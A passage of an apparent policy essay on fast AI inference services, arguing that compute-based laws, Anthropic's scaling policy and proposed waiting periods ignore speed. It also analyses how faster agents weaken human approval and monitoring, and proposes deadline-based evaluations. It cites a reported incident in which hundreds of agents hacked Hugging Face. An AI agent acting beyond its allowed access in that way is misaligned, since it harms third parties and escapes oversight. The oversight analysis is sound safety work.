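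Sol Ultrafast is a harder case because it is faster than standard Sol without being less capable. OpenAI's announcement describes uses, customers and hardware but mentions no safety evaluation of the faster service. Perhaps OpenAI considers its tests of standard Sol sufficient, which would be reasonable for any test without a time limit. The question became more serious with Astra, the next model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and warned that more capable models could enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". Two months later, it was selling Astra at up to eight times the standard speed.

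Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied on a measure that does not account for speed. The October 2024 version required a full assessment when a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which Anthropic defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute. This measure converts better training methods into the equivalent amount of extra training, so faster generation does not increase it. The same version also required a new assessment once six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. That rule could eventually bring a fast service under review, but because of the time elapsed, not the service's speed.

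Laws that rely on training computation do not account for speed, for the same reason. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. A model's training computation does not grow when a company runs the finished model on faster chips. The California law also requires a public report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but a faster service with identical weights probably does not count as one.

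The EU has other criteria besides training computation. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model short of the state of the art may still pose systemic risk because of its reach or scalability. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also lists scalability as a source of systemic risk, and gives "rapid inference" as an example. The same list includes access to computing power that lets a model work faster.

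A company that follows the Code should therefore consider speed when it assesses a model's risks. But the Code doesn't set a threshold in tokens per second that triggers a new assessment, so the company must judge whether a speed-up matters. The Code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, though following it is one way to meet the obligations of the AI Act.

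### Would Amodei's measures cover a faster model?

The "speed limit" proposed in Amodei's November 2026 essay applies to how fast AI companies improve their models, not how fast the models run. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor. A waiting period would temporarily keep a new model out of this work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

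Whether these measures would apply to a faster version of an existing model depends on their wording. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the 14-day commitment, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes most of the proposals for legislation:

| Measure | What sets it off | Would a faster service with the same weights be covered? |
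|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | No, because nobody has trained a new model |
| Proposed 60–90 day wait | A frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" | Only if capability includes speed |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of its next model's training | No |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | New frontier models | Probably not |
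| Proposed risk assessments | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Probably not |
| Proposed embedded evaluators | Nothing in particular, since they have continuing access | They could examine it |
| Proposed government power to block releases | Unacceptable risk to the public | Yes, if someone shows the risk |

A speed-up would not trigger most of the automatic measures, though those that rely on somebody's judgement could still apply. Anthropic could probably offer a much faster Fable 5.2 during its current pause, and give its own researchers that version on the first day, without breaking any of these commitments.

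This is a little odd, because Amodei includes speed in his own definition of powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a system that is smarter than leading experts in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Sol Ultrafast already writes within that range, at 89 times the speed at which Steinhardt estimates people think in words.

OpenAI's proposals have a similar gap. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, quotes Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes". They single out perplexity as important for monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the same weights get the same score at any speed.

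The gap could matter even if a faster service sped up research only slightly. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 14-day wait applied throughout a period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. If that milestone were a year away, a service that made research 4% faster would offset the delay. By Amdahl's law, a 14-fold speed-up in text generation would be enough if researchers spent only about 4% of their working time waiting for it, roughly the share that METR measured among programmers in 2025. Lifland expects the 60–90 day wait to cause a delay of about two months, and research would have to go about 20% faster to offset that within a year.

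A pause could also free resources that a company then puts into speed. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspects that Anthropic may use the six-week pause to further train models it has already pretrained. It could also use some of the idle chips to run its current models faster for its own staff, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Such a cap would deal with speed better than a waiting period does, if it counted the chips that run research agents. Faster service lowers a chip's total output, so a capped company would have to run fewer agents or experiments to get more speed. New hardware that produced tokens faster without this loss would weaken that constraint.

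A waiting period could also cover speed if it were reworded to start whenever a company gives its researchers a system that does substantially more research per week, whether because the model is smarter or because it is faster. That would be harder to verify than the end date of a training run. Companies make small efficiency improvements all the time, so the rule would also need a minimum improvement, such as a doubling of speed. Häggström would see little point in such refinements because he considers 14 days hopelessly short. Even over six generations of models, that wait would add only 12 weeks.

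### Time to notice and stop a mistake

If a person is supervising AI agents, the number of further steps they take before the person can stop them is roughly:

steps before stopping = number of agents × reaction time ÷ time per step

The typical Codex step in the *TraceLab* sessions lasts 6.4 seconds, so someone who needs a minute to notice a problem and press stop will be about 9 steps too late. If generation becomes 14 times faster, each step takes 3.6 seconds and the delay grows to about 17 steps. If the wait for the first token also halves, it grows to about 29. The steps taken in that minute may be harmless, such as reading a file, or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database.

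Running more agents multiplies the number of steps taken before a supervisor can react. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At ordinary speed, 300 agents would together take about 2,800 steps in the minute a supervisor might need to react. In a case like that, slowing generation would help much less than running fewer agents or restricting what they can do.

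Even an ordinary model, at 54 tokens per second, writes about 2,400 words per minute, ten times as fast as a person reads. At 750 tokens per second, it would take about 140 people to read a single agent's output as it appeared. It was already impractical to supervise a model by reading along before the fast services arrived, so they have reduced human supervision by less than the 14-fold difference in speed suggests.

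A rule that an agent must wait for permission before a dangerous action works at any speed, because the agent stops until somebody answers. But the faster the agent works, the larger the share of time it spends waiting. If an agent works for 16 minutes and waits 2 minutes for approvals, the waiting takes up 11% of the total. If it worked eight times as fast, the waiting would take up half, and the person would have a much stronger reason to approve without looking or to switch the approvals off.

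The same applies to automatic monitors, which check an agent's actions before they take effect. A monitor can also run on fast hardware, and it can read much faster than the agent writes. But a 2-second check makes the ordinary 6.4-second step 31% longer and nearly doubles the length of a 2.1-second step. An operator who has paid for speed may prefer a monitor that checks actions afterwards, when the harm may already be done.

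AI developers sometimes leave out checks for speed. OpenAI designed Spark to make small edits and to run a program's tests only when the user asks. That makes sense when a programmer is watching every change, but it is risky if the same settings carry over to unattended work.

Operators could instead spend the saved time on safety. If a task that used to take an hour now takes 11 minutes, a second model can look for mistakes, the agent can test its work, and a person can read the result in the remaining 49 minutes, and the user still gets the work no later than before. Faster agents may also make it easier for people to pay attention, since someone who gets an answer after 11 minutes is more likely to remember what they asked for than someone who waits an hour. Both benefits depend on the operator choosing to check the work rather than finish sooner.

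Defenders gain most from speed when something has already gone wrong. For example, OpenAI uses Sol Ultrafast during outages, though its engineers still decide what to do and when to deploy a repair. The company also suggests using it to spot suspicious financial transactions while there is still time to act. In both cases, a team with a slow model may have to act before the analysis is ready.

Much other defensive work can be done in advance, so more copies help as much as faster ones. For example, Anthropic aimed to build an automated system that could match hundreds of outside testers combined at finding ways around its chemical and biological misuse filters. It reached this goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Many copies can try different attacks on a filter at the same time, and the company can postpone a launch if the testing takes too long.

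Faster inference seems to make unattended agents harder to supervise and emergencies easier to respond to. The supervision problem is probably larger, because agents work unattended every day and emergencies are rare. But there are known ways to reduce the supervision problem, such as restricting permissions, running fewer agents and checking their work more, if operators are willing to give up some of the time they saved.

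### Testing at stated deadlines

Most of these disagreements would be easier to settle if developers reported how often a system succeeds by several different deadlines. The table below shows what such a report might look like. The numbers are invented, apart from the speed-up of 5.6 that Cerebras measured. They assume that the model eventually completes 70% of the tasks, that the median successful run takes an hour at standard speed, and that about two thirds of successful runs take between 22 minutes and 2.7 hours:

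| Deadline | Standard | Ultrafast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 16% |
| 15 minutes | 6% | 44% |
| 1 hour | 35% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 69% | 70% |
| None | 70% | 70% |

An ordinary test result would include only the bottom row and show no difference between the services. An average time per task would show that Ultrafast is quicker, but not that the extra speed adds 38 percentage points at 15 minutes and only one at eight hours.

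Evaluators would have to choose the deadlines before running the test, and should base them on the use or risk they are studying. For a cyberattack, a sensible deadline is the time defenders usually need to install a patch. For a support agent, it might be how long a customer will wait on the phone. Both services should get the same tasks, reasoning settings and tools, and late answers should count as failures. Evaluators should also report the cost per attempt and the number of attempts, since a rare success within five minutes could be luck.

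If the model doesn't know the deadline, evaluators can fill in the whole table from one set of long runs by recording when each one finished. If it does know, they need separate runs for each deadline, because a model with five minutes should work differently from one with eight hours. Telling the model the deadline is closer to real use and also tests whether it can manage its time, which many models do badly.

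Evaluators could estimate results for a faster service before it exists. When OpenAI compared Spark with the larger model, it estimated each task's duration by adding the time spent generating text, reading the input, running tools and using the network. An evaluator can take the token counts and tool times from ordinary runs, redo this sum at a higher generation speed, and see which runs would have met the deadline. This would let a developer look for dangerous results before turning on a fast tier. The method assumes that the model would have taken the same steps, so it can't show what a model would do with extra time to think.

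The calculation also fails in a moving environment, where acting sooner leads to a different situation. Aggarwal and Welleck's method of slowing the environment works better there. Slowing a simulated network or trading floor 14-fold would give a rough estimate of how a model that responds 14 times as fast would perform. The estimate would be too favourable if the real delay included network or tool time, which faster generation doesn't shorten.

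The same tests could measure how well supervision works at each speed the developer plans to sell. An evaluator could have an agent begin a harmful action in a simulated company, then raise an alarm and wait 10 seconds, one minute or ten minutes before ordering the agent to stop. The evaluator would count the irreversible steps the agent completed before it stopped.
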